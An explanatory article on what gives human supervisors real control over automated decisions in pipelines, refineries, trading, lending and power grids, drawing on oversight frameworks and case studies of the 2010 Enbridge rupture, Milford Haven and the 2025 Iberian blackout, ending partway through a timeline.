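# Human oversight of automated decisions in networked control systems

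## What it takes for a supervisor to be in control

A networked control system connects sensors, software and actuators over a network, so that a decision in one place acts on equipment or accounts somewhere else. Power grids, pipelines and chemical plants use such systems to control equipment, while trading firms and lenders use them to act on accounts. In industry, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology. Most networked control systems have a human supervisor, such as a control-room operator, a trader or a credit officer, whose job is to watch what the automation does and step in when it goes wrong.

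Some supervisors can stop a pump or cancel an order within seconds of noticing a fault, while others are nominal approvers, whose approval the procedure requires but who cannot in practice change the outcome. Whether a supervisor is in control depends on details of timing, screens, training and permissions, which only make sense in light of the sequence of events and the supervisor's place in it.

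### From measurement to action

The activation chain is the sequence from measurement through decision and approval to action. In a chemical plant, for example, the pressure in a reactor vessel has to stay below a limit. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the value to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the value with the set point, the target that the plant's staff have chosen, and calculates how far to open a valve. An actuator, typically a motor or a pneumatic drive, moves the valve. The sensor then measures the new pressure, and the loop repeats without any person taking part.

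Meanwhile, the network carries the same readings to a control room, where supervisory software displays them and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit. The operator can change the set point, control the valve manually or shut the unit down. If the pressure climbs anyway, a separate protective device trips the unit automatically. People are therefore involved at several points. Engineers choose the trip limits months in advance, the operator watches during the shift and may have to confirm a restart, and someone may read the logs the next morning.

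In a trading firm, the measurement is a price. A data feed delivers it to a program, the program calculates what to buy or sell, other software checks the order against limits, and the exchange executes it, often in a fraction of a second. A trader or risk manager can set the limits beforehand, answer a query about an unusual order, or watch positions build up and intervene. The person's discretion varies. Users can dismiss an alert called a soft warning and proceed, but they cannot override a hard block, which is an automatic limit. A kill function stops an automated system or cancels all its orders at once.

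Lending decisions are slower. A model scores the applicant's data, software compares the score with a cut-off, and a credit officer may or may not look at the file before the lender sends a refusal. The officer may have enough time to review the case, but control also depends on what the file shows besides the score and whether the officer is allowed to override it.

### In the loop and on the loop

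Engineers and lawyers usually describe these positions as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the action does not happen until a person acts, as when a restart waits for confirmation. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as with the pressure controller.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the image of a loop hides the person's causal role, which is what matters. In their terms, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person could prevent, modify or override them. They call the first position a gate and the second a switch. A well-known scale of automation levels from 2000 places the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer executes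 its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then executes. Although the levels are adjacent, their results differ if the operator has left the room, because nothing happens at level 5 while the action goes ahead at level 6.

That makes the gate look like the safer design, and often it is. It is not always, since in some processes doing nothing is the dangerous option, and a gate with no one at it blocks the remedy along with the mistake. There is a worse problem too. A person who has to click "approve" on every output is a necessary link in the chain and may still exercise no judgement whatever. For this reason Baum and Laux separate presence from oversight. Their overseer is someone systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A rubber-stamping approver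 is in the loop and oversees nothing. (Legal duties of oversight turn partly on this distinction.)

This is partly a matter of definition. Baum and Laux classify all oversight as corrective, but an approver who refuses a bad order stops it as surely as someone who throws a switch. They allow one person to hold both roles but treat this as a design problem, because someone whose job is to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to judge it. One of their remedies is a second, independent overseer who reviews patterns across many decisions.

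If an output needs a supervisor's sign-off to take effect, the sign-off is a gate, even when it is routine. When no sign-off is needed, a supervisor who watches and deliberately does nothing makes no causal difference to that output. The watching still has value, because the supervisor would have intervened if the output had been defective.

A supervisor in the corrective role can correct a process in real time, review it periodically and adjust its future behaviour, or set its limits before it runs and perhaps revise them later. Only the real-time supervisor can change a decision under way. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust the sensitivity of the braking in advance. The trip limits on the reactor vessel work the same way, in that any human control over a trip comes from choosing the limit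 beforehand.

### How much the person's answer can change

A person's causal position does not determine how much influence they have. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, in this case a human, and continues with the answer. All the possible runs of such a program can be drawn as a tree. A question to the human counts as a "real query" only if the tree forks at that point and the program could still produce more than one output afterwards. The human may also call an emergency stop, which ends the run with no output and does not count as one of the outputs.

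Write *M*(*x*, *h*) for what the machine produces from input *x* when the human gives answers *h*. In the arrangement that Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, there are no real queries, so *M*(*x*, *h*) is the same for every *h* that lets the program finish. The person can halt the process and can change nothing else. In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer to it is the output: the machine prepares some material *m*(*x*), and the result is *h*(*m*(*x*)). The person chooses the outcome, but only from what the machine has prepared. In involved interaction there are several real queries, with no limit fixed beforehand, and each answer can alter what the machine computes next. Here the person can change the course of the calculation as well as its result. (In the vocabulary of computability theory the three correspond to a total function, a many-one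 reduction and a Turing reduction.)

Their example is a route planner. It can present one route for the driver to accept or reject, or offer the fastest and the most economical routes and let the driver choose. It can also ask when and why the driver is travelling, and may then recommend the train instead. In lending, an officer at the endpoint receives a probability of default and has to decide what to do with it. An officer in an involved arrangement might face questions along the way, such as whether the applicant's postcode is relevant or what to use in place of a missing credit history.

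The two schemes can classify the same supervisor differently. A supervisor who must press either "approve" or "reject" is in the loop for Baum and Laux, because nothing happens until one is pressed. For Chiodo and colleagues, the same supervisor is a trivial monitor, because the content of the decision is already settled. "Human in the loop" can therefore describe someone who can only approve or reject a decision.

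"Trivial" is a computational label, though, and it can mislead when applied to a plant. An operator may only need to halt a reactor at the right moment, and Chiodo and colleagues grant in a footnote that this may be a crucial safety role. But when stopping a system is itself harmful, a person who can only stop it has little control, as with an operator whose only option is to switch off a hospital's power supply.

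Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where it is feasible, and at least endpoint action in high-stakes settings. They acknowledge that long interaction tires people and makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a bad result came from the human's answers or the machine's questions, so responsibility is harder to assign. The formalism also ignores the limits of what people can handle. For example, answering twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance is computationally equivalent to making one choice among 2^20 (about a million) options, which nobody could do in practice.

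### The work that automation leaves behind

Even if the design gives the supervisor real influence, the supervisor must still be able to use it. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the classic argument that automation erodes this ability.

Designers regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and designers give little thought to supporting those tasks. The tasks fall into two groups, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

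Taking over from automation requires both physical skill and knowledge of the process. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people retrieve what they use often and learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than average but has less because of the automation. Bainbridge also reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

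The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand might come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and must make decisions with minimal information.

Bainbridge thinks that monitoring an automated system is in some respects impossible for a person. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, she writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, and someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller also compensates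 for a developing fault, which hides the trend until it is beyond control. If a company installed the computer because it can decide faster and consider more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. The operator can only assess whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the company considered inadequate.

Bainbridge based her argument on existing findings from process control and aviation, not on an experiment of her own, and its strength varies with the plant. She acknowledges that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The problem is worst in the most reliable systems, which give operators the least practice and so may need the greatest investment in training. Her remedies include a period of hands-on control in each shift and regular simulator practice, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that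 nobody has foreseen. She argues that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response rather than a human one, and that the process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, without checking it against other evidence. It is a problem of belief more than skill. An operator who concludes that all is well because no alarm has sounded may be showing this bias, as may a credit officer who signs off on whatever the score suggests. Researchers have measured in experiments how often reviewers do this.

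### Control by people who are not in the room

On a broader account, control may lie with people other than the operator at the console. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis and set two necessary conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. The paper's example of a failure is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background, and would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. The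 tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) summarises it, understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. That human may be an engineer who left years ago, so a system can be under meaningful human control in this sense while its operator can do very little. Kozlovski objects that reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single action, and the tracking condition then does not clearly determine what the system should have done.

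### Five conditions

For the supervisor on duty, the requirements are more concrete. Real control takes five things, and each can fail while the others hold.

- *Time to decide.* In 2018 an Uber test car gave its safety driver the first warning 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, as Chiodo and colleagues recount.
- *Relevant information.* When Notre-Dame cathedral caught fire in 2019, the monitoring office received the message "fire" without the exact location.
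- *Competence to judge it.* The employee who received that message was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised.
- *Authority to refuse*, or more generally to act on one's own judgement. The same employee rang his manager before anyone called the fire brigade, and had to wait for the manager to ring back.
- *A means of intervention that works.* Liu and Xu imagine a diagnostic system whose algorithm overrules the physician's correction, so that the correction has no effect.

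Real failures rarely have a single cause. In the Uber crash, the warning came late, but the driver had also been looking down for about six seconds, after 19 minutes in which the car had required no action from her. The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and gave the driver no warning for nearly all of that time. At Notre-Dame, the call to the fire brigade came more than half an hour after the first detection. Chiodo and colleagues list both insufficient power and a lack of courage, and it is hard to tell from outside which of them kept the employee from making the call himself.

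Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in an industrial crisis. They draw on an alarm-management guideline under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. As a lower bound, they point to the airline crew who lost all engine power over New York in 2009. That crew had long experience and an excellent cockpit, and took about two minutes to decide to ditch in the Hudson. I would treat these as planning figures, because they rest on a guideline and a few accidents, and a practised operator can certainly press a stop button faster. Their order of magnitude is still useful, since it shows that a fault that runs its course in seconds gives no operator time to diagnose it.

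A supervisor can also receive more information than there is time to use. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them, so the operator knows less despite having more data. The problem is common. Johnsen and Park report that when Norway's petroleum regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks. A less noticeable problem arises when everything the supervisor knows comes from the system under supervision. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to match the warning software's model. The clinician can still override an alert, but has less independent basis for doing so.

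Sterz and colleagues (2024), whom Chiodo and colleagues cite, divide the requirements differently. They require a supervisor to have an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The five conditions do not include intentions. Bad motives are a separate problem from lack of control, since a supervisor who has them may still be fully in control.

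### The counterfactual test

A supervisor is in control only if the outcome would change when a competent person in that role judged the machine wrong. Many nominal approvers fail this test. The operator of the reactor vessel passes it, provided that the valve still responds and the pressure is rising slowly enough. A credit officer whose employer forbids any departure from the score fails it, as does a trader who can see a program misbehaving but has no way to stop it.

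The question resembles the "real query" of Chiodo and colleagues, except that it counts stopping the machine as changing the outcome. It assumes a competent supervisor so that the answer depends on the arrangement and not on who is on shift. Because it also assumes that the supervisor has already reached the right judgement, it mainly tests whether they have the authority, means and time to intervene. Whether the actual person would reach that judgement depends on information, competence and resistance to automation bias. An arrangement must pass this test to give real control, but it may pass and still fail in practice.

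The override rate, the share of machine decisions that the reviewing person changes, is not enough to establish whether a supervisor is in control. A rate near zero could mean that the machine is excellent and the supervisor vigilant, or that the machine is poor and the supervisor approves everything. Distinguishing between these requires a record of what the supervisor did after the machine was wrong. Such cases can come from accidents or from deliberately planted errors.

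## The Enbridge pipeline rupture of 2010: operators who misread their alarms

When an oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, the supervisors explained away the automatic alarms, which in this case were right. Enbridge, a Canadian company, controlled the pipeline, Line 6B, from Edmonton, Alberta. Its control-room staff could have sealed the line for more than 17 hours after it broke, and in that time they twice pumped more oil into it. The rupture is unusually well documented. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is the fullest account and draws on alarm data, recorded calls and interviews.

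### Seventeen hours

On Sunday 25 July an operator was shutting down Line 6B for a scheduled ten-hour pause. At 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of the shutdown, a crack nearly seven feet long opened just downstream of the Marshall pump station. The station stopped automatically, and alarms for an invalid pressure, low pressure at the pump inlet and the station's shutdown appeared on the operator's screen almost at once. He was about to stop that station anyway, and he did not recognise the rupture.

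Within five minutes the leak-detection software, the Material Balance System, also raised an alarm. The system used a hydraulic model of the pipeline to calculate the expected flow and pressure, and compared them with the meter readings. Its alarms came in three grades (5 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours), with the shortest time indicating the largest leak. This was a 5-minute alarm. At 6:05 an analyst who assessed such alarms told the operator that the cause was column separation, a pocket of vapour in the line.

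Soon afterwards the alarm cleared. The software detects imbalances in the flow, so its alarms clear when the flow stops, even if there is a leak. Two operators told investigators that once the alarm had cleared, they were no longer concerned about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero all night.

The next shift's operator knew about the planned restart but not about the alarms, and Enbridge did not require a written record of shift handovers. He started the pumps at 4:04 a.m. and had another 5-minute leak alarm by 4:12. A second analyst also attributed it to column separation. During pumping, the pressure leaving Marshall never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch. The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal in Sarnia, Ontario, that either the line had drained during the pause "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At about 5:00 he reported that oil was entering the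 line at roughly 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since pumping began. The shift lead had him shut down the pumps.

At 6:35 the other shift lead called the supervisor on call, who saw two possibilities, a leak or column separation. The analyst told them the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor advised trying again. The Sarnia operator had told both shift leads and the analyst that he suspected a leak, but the analyst dismissed this. The second run lasted from 7:20 to 7:52, with more leak alarms and almost no pressure. As his shift ended, the Edmonton operator told Sarnia that it looked like a leak.

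On the third shift, a new operator reviewed the recorded pressures, noticed the large drop during the original shutdown and told his shift lead. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager didn't think so, because the weather was perfect and nobody had phoned, and he said people would surely notice and smell a rupture. He was willing to let the control room start the line a third time.

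People near Marshall had been phoning the emergency services since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for natural gas, found none and left, and dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. The emergency services and Enbridge did not call each other. At 11:17 a.m. a gas and electricity utility worker responding to the gas-leak calls phoned Enbridge's emergency line to report oil running into a creek. Staff closed the remote valves one minute later.

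The NTSB puts the spill at about 843,000 gallons and found that operators pumped about 683,000 gallons of that, or 81 percent, into the pipe during the two restarts. Without those 90 minutes of pumping, about 160,000 gallons would have escaped. By 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people had reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

### One alarm, two explanations

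Column separation occurs when the pressure in a pipeline falls low enough for the oil to vaporise. The vapour leaves a gap in the column of liquid, which operators close by raising the pressure, often by pumping in more oil. A large leak also leaves a gap, and the leak-detection software shows the same thing in both cases. But if the pipeline has ruptured, pumping in more oil makes the spill worse.

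The software could not distinguish a leak from column separation, but operators could have done so using other evidence in the control room. The gaps in column separation usually form at high points, and the ground around Marshall is nearly flat, with a net rise of about 30 feet to the next station. Enbridge's records contained only three leak alarms on Line 6B that staff had attributed to column separation, none near Marshall. The company also had a list of "leak triggers", such as a sudden drop in pressure, an automatic station shutdown while pressure fell, or an active leak alarm. Three triggers required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to the field, and the first operator had all three within minutes.

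One of Enbridge's procedures required staff to treat a shortfall of more than 10 percent between oil pumped in and oil received as a confirmed leak. Even if the flow during the first restart averaged only half the rate the operator quoted, nearly two-thirds of the oil was missing. The analyst said the oil was filling the line instead of flowing through it, but pressure rises in a line as it fills. The shift lead had estimated that filling the gap would take about 20 minutes, and after almost an hour there was still very little pressure beyond Marshall.

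Experience made it easy for staff to accept the wrong explanation. One analyst said that three out of five calls about leak alarms on a typical 12-hour shift were column separation. Calls averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 a shift in 2010, which would make roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year, and few of the operators or shift leads involved had ever been through a real rupture. The NTSB considers it natural that staff assumed column separation. That was a good bet for the average alarm across Enbridge's network, but a poor one for this alarm at this location. Treating column separation as a leak causes a delay and a trip for a field worker, which is far less serious than treating a leak as column separation. The investigators therefore criticized Enbridge's procedures for not making staff rule out a leak first.

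The staff's behavior doesn't quite fit the usual picture of automation bias, because they disbelieved the leak alarm whenever it sounded but felt reassured when it cleared. The regional manager was similarly reassured by the absence of phone calls. The investigators found no sign that anyone in the control room had contacted people around Marshall to check, so the absence of calls was very weak evidence that there was no leak.

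### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge had made this mistake before. In March 1991 its Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons of oil. Edmonton staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. Afterwards the company adopted what its operators came to call the ten-minute rule. If they could not explain an abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes, they had to shut the line down and isolate it until someone resolved the problem.

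The rule was a sensible response to the difficulty of telling a leak from a gap, because an operator could apply it without knowing whether there was a leak. The operator only had to know that ten minutes had passed without an explanation.

At 4:24 a.m. on 26 July the operator told a shift lead that he had been pumping for ten minutes without pressure, though by the NTSB's times it was twenty. The lead and the analyst told him to carry on. Meanwhile a second operator pointed the other shift lead to a draft procedure that Enbridge had sent out for comment in May. For a line with a known column separation, staff would first calculate how long it would take to refill, and the ten-minute limit would begin only after that time had passed. The shift lead knew it was a draft, and he made the calculation while the pumps were running, although the draft called for it before the start. He estimated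 20 minutes, so the draft would have allowed about half an hour of pumping in total, but the first run lasted 59 minutes.

The draft procedure was needed because an operator cannot always refill a drained line in ten minutes. One of the operators on duty that night had used it earlier that year to start a line that the company had deliberately emptied. Its weakness was that it applied to a "known" column separation, and nobody had established that there was one. Once the analyst had supplied an explanation, the ten-minute limit no longer protected against that explanation being wrong.

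An operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. The investigators compare this to the "normalization" of rule-breaking that the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Managers still believed that the rule would keep any spill small, but in practice staff treated it as a warning they could set aside whenever they had a plausible reason.

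### Which conditions held

Two of the five conditions clearly held. Enbridge's staff had all night to act, including ten hours when the line was not supposed to run, whereas operators in the Iberian blackout of 2025 faced a collapse that took seconds. The Enbridge staff's means of intervention also worked, since the valves were closed within a minute of the phone call.

Enbridge's procedures also gave operators the authority to stop a line for any safety reason, and the NTSB found that they could do so without fear of repercussions. But the operator who suspected a leak had three and a half years' experience, and he told investigators that he assumed the shift leads knew at least as much as he did. The shift leads saw themselves mainly as managers of people, and the supervisor on call deferred to the analyst, who effectively ran the team despite being outside the chain of command.

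The night-shift analyst may not have thought he was deciding whether to restart the line. Control-room staff expected an analyst to declare each alarm "valid" or "false". An operator needed approval from a supervisor or regional manager to restart the line after a valid alarm, but not after a false one. The analysts' own flowchart used neither word. When it pointed to column separation, the analyst was supposed to say that the software was unreliable and that the operator had to decide whether to start the line. The night-shift analyst later said that it was the operator's job to judge from the pressures whether there was a leak. Each side therefore thought the other was making the decision. The accurate answer would have been that the software could not tell whether there was a leak, but the control room understood the alarm to be "false".

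The information condition is harder to judge. The leak alarm alone could not distinguish a rupture from a gap, the night shift never learned of the first evening's alarms, and the emergency calls never reached Edmonton. Still, the control room had enough evidence to interpret the alarms correctly, and the third shift's operator found an important part of it when he reviewed earlier pressure data soon after coming on duty. The condition was therefore met for the control room as a whole, but not at the alarm screen or the handover.

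The failure in competence was clearer. Operators practised responding to leaks in a simulator once a year, but the simulator did not include the leak-detection software's alarms, so they never rehearsed interpreting them. At least one operator and one shift lead had no training on the software. Federal rules required operators to prove their knowledge every three years but had no similar requirement for shift leads, analysts or supervisors. Length of service did not help much. The two operators on duty when the pipeline ruptured had 29 and 30 years' experience, and the analyst who called the alarms false had spent 20 years as an operator.

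By the counterfactual test in the first section, Enbridge's staff were in control rather than nominal approvers. The line would not have restarted if a competent operator had judged that it was leaking and refused to start it. Most of the oil escaped because of the staff's decisions.

### Milford Haven: too many alarms to read

The staff at Marshall had time to think about each alarm, unlike the operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where an explosion and fires occurred on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists causes that include poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The graphics on the control panel gave no proper overview of the process, and excessive alarms made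 the operators' response less effective.

Reports usually give a figure of 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If two operators had divided them equally, each would still have faced a new alarm every 4.8 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the text, let alone check it against a display or act on it. By Johnsen and Park's ten-minute estimate, 11 minutes would have been barely enough even if the operators had had a clear picture of the plant.

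An alarm flood like this one defeats a supervisor even when each alarm is trustworthy. Enbridge had a different problem, which was that staff had learned to discount the leak alarms. Its analysts received only a handful of calls in 12 hours, so the leak alarms were not hidden among many others. Enbridge's control system also used the same sound for every alarm, whatever its urgency, which cannot have helped. Alarm floods and distrust can reinforce each other, because operators who receive many pointless alarms learn to ignore them. The American Petroleum Institute warns in its leak detection guidance, which the NTSB cites, that too many alarms damage a system's credibility and may breed complacency.

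The operators at Milford Haven could have shut the unit down without diagnosing the problem. HSE's list of causes includes attempts to keep it running when it should have been shut down. In both accidents, people kept trying to restore normal operation while they were unsure what was wrong.

### Control-room rules and alarm targets

The main US rule on pipeline control rooms predates the Marshall accident, but companies did not have to comply with its main provisions until August 2011, a year after the rupture. In 2005 the NTSB published a study of 13 accidents on pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, and in ten of them controllers had been slow to recognise the leak. Congress responded with a law in 2006. The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), issued the rule in 2009. It covers fatigue, screen design and alarm review.

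The rule would probably not have changed much that night. The 2005 study had recommended computer-based leak detection on most lines and a policy for reviewing alarms. Enbridge already had the leak detection, and it did raise alarms. After Marshall, the investigators focused on the people interpreting those alarms. They asked PHMSA to require team training, modelled on that of airline crews, and to extend the operators' qualification tests to everyone in the control room who takes part in operating decisions. PHMSA has since added team training to the rule.

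Plants generally look to two industry documents for guidance on alarm rates, the British guideline EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2. In both, about one alarm every ten minutes per operator is an acceptable long-run average, which matches the six an hour that Johnsen and Park use. An operator can manage roughly two every ten minutes at most, and an alarm flood begins at about ten in ten minutes. Milford Haven's rate was 250 times the acceptable average and 25 times the threshold for a flood.

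An average alarm rate is a weak safeguard against alarm floods, though. At six alarms an hour, an operator receives 4,320 in a 30-day month. A burst of 275 more would raise that month's average only to about 6.4 an hour, so a plant could have a flood like the one at Milford Haven and still report an acceptable average. Measuring how often floods occur and how severe they are is more informative.

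Outsiders cannot easily check whether plants meet even the average, because the alarm counts are in the companies' own logs. The most useful recent evidence comes from the Norwegian audits of 2021 and 2022, in which only one installation received no remarks. Auditors may object to alarm priorities or screen layouts as well as to the number of alarms, so the audits do not show how many installations exceeded the target. They do suggest that alarm problems were still common on offshore installations almost three decades after Milford Haven, even though the industry is closely regulated.

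### A failure of training or of oversight?

One could object that we can learn little about human oversight from this case. On this view, Enbridge trained its people badly and tolerated rule-breaking, and a better-run company would have caught the leak in minutes.

The NTSB names "pervasive organizational failures" in its finding of probable cause, including inadequate training of control-room staff. The control room did not cause the rupture itself, since a 2005 inspection had found six crack-like defects in that segment and Enbridge had left them unrepaired. PHMSA's preliminary list of 24 violations included eleven for failing to follow control-room procedures and three for failing to stop the line. Canada's National Energy Board, which later checked the Edmonton control room's compliance, likewise wrote that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted alarms and had not followed approved procedures.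 The trade magazine ISHN reported that the NTSB's chairman at the time compared the employees to the Keystone Kops and said they had ignored their own shutdown procedures through three shifts. Only the second shift pumped oil into the broken line, so her criticism was somewhat unfair to the first and third.

I think the objection is right about the causes but wrong to treat them as separate from oversight. Overseeing anything requires competence and information, so a company that fails to provide them has failed to provide oversight, whatever authority it gives its operators. The objection does show that the failure was not inevitable. The third shift's operator noticed the pressure drop using the same screens the other operators had, so the Marshall rupture does not prove that people cannot supervise pipelines.

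It is less clear that better management would have been enough. Operators responded slowly in 10 of 13 accidents, which suggests a difficulty that goes beyond one company. In September 2010, less than two months after Marshall, another company's gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, and the NTSB found similar confusion over roles in that company's control room. This evidence comes only from accidents, and investigators may never have heard about leaks that operators caught promptly. But in ordinary work, too, every alarm that turns out to be column separation makes the next one easier to dismiss, and operators have only one or two simulator sessions a year to counter that.

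Enbridge's remedies went partly in this direction. It doubled emergency simulator sessions to two a year, added technical specialists to the control room and introduced procedures for documenting shift changes. It also barred operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures, and told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. This last rule stops analysts from taking over the team, but gives them no obvious way to report that the software can't show whether an alarm is valid.

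The ban on overriding the ten-minute rule still depends on people obeying it. An automatic block that stopped the pumps after ten minutes without pressure would have cut the pumping that morning from about 90 minutes to 20, without anyone having to interpret an alarm. It would also have prevented operators from refilling a line that really had drained, unless someone could switch the block off.

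## The Iberian blackout of 2025: manual switching in a collapse that took seconds

On 28 April 2025, the staff running Spain's electricity grid had 84 seconds between the start of a final rise in voltage and the loss of the last link to the rest of Europe, whereas Enbridge's staff had hours to stop pumping. More than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and engineers did not finish restoring Spain's transmission grid until about 4 a.m. the next day. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had unused equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but someone had to switch it on manually.

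ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report in March 2026 and summarised it for journalists in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed timeline based on the full 472-page report.

### Voltage, reactive power and reactors

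An alternating-current grid carries two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts, runs motors and lamps. Reactive power, measured in megavars, flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work, but it largely determines the voltage. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. Voltage rises where equipment produces too much reactive power and falls where it absorbs too much.

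A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power, as the power engineer Janusz Bialek explains in a lecture, *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026). Production depends on the square of the voltage, which hardly changes, while absorption depends on the square of the current, which changes a great deal. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter and production stays about the same. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

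Grid operators have two main ways to counter this. Large conventional generators can adjust their reactive power automatically and continuously, which engineers call dynamic voltage control. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Connecting one lowers the voltage by a step, and disconnecting it raises the voltage. In Spain, staff switched the reactors manually.

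Wind and solar plants can also control voltage, but Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, gives the most absorbing setting as a power factor of 0.98, which makes the ratio about 0.2. At that setting, a plant that cuts its output by 100 megawatts absorbs about 20 megavars less, even if the voltage is already too high.

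Spain's voltage limits also left little margin. The European operating range for a 400-kilovolt grid is 380 to 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Its power plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore reach the voltage at which some plants were entitled to disconnect while still being within its permitted range.

### A remedy that raised the voltage

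The day had started with little dynamic voltage control. Red Eléctrica had scheduled two generators to provide it in the south-west, but one became unavailable the night before and the company did not replace it. According to Bialek, only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage that day, mostly in the centre and north, although voltage has to be controlled locally.

At 12:03 p.m. power flows in Iberia began to oscillate about 0.63 times a second and continued to do so for five minutes. The panel traced this oscillation to the power electronics that connect generation to the grid in one area of southern Spain. A second, slower oscillation, with about one swing every five seconds, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. It followed a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

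Large oscillations can disconnect plants or pull a grid apart, so the Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed for such cases. Red Eléctrica reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines to strengthen the network and cut solar output in the south to reduce exports to France. It also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations.

All three measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines spread the current across more paths, the export cut reduced the load further and made the solar plants absorb less reactive power, and the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed any. Unlike Enbridge's staff, the operators followed their procedure, and ENTSO-E considers that it damped the oscillations. EPRI is less convinced, because the oscillations kept returning that morning and its estimates put the damping close to zero while they lasted. By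 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts.

### Eighty-four seconds

From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points in Spain. Large renewable plants were reducing their output by about 500 megawatts. At a ratio of 0.2 megavars absorbed per megawatt generated, this would have removed up to 100 megavars of absorption. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 megawatts, partly for reasons investigators have not established. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off automatically when their voltage got too high.

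| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | The final voltage rise begins |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts of solar generation |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 77–78 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnects in several provinces |
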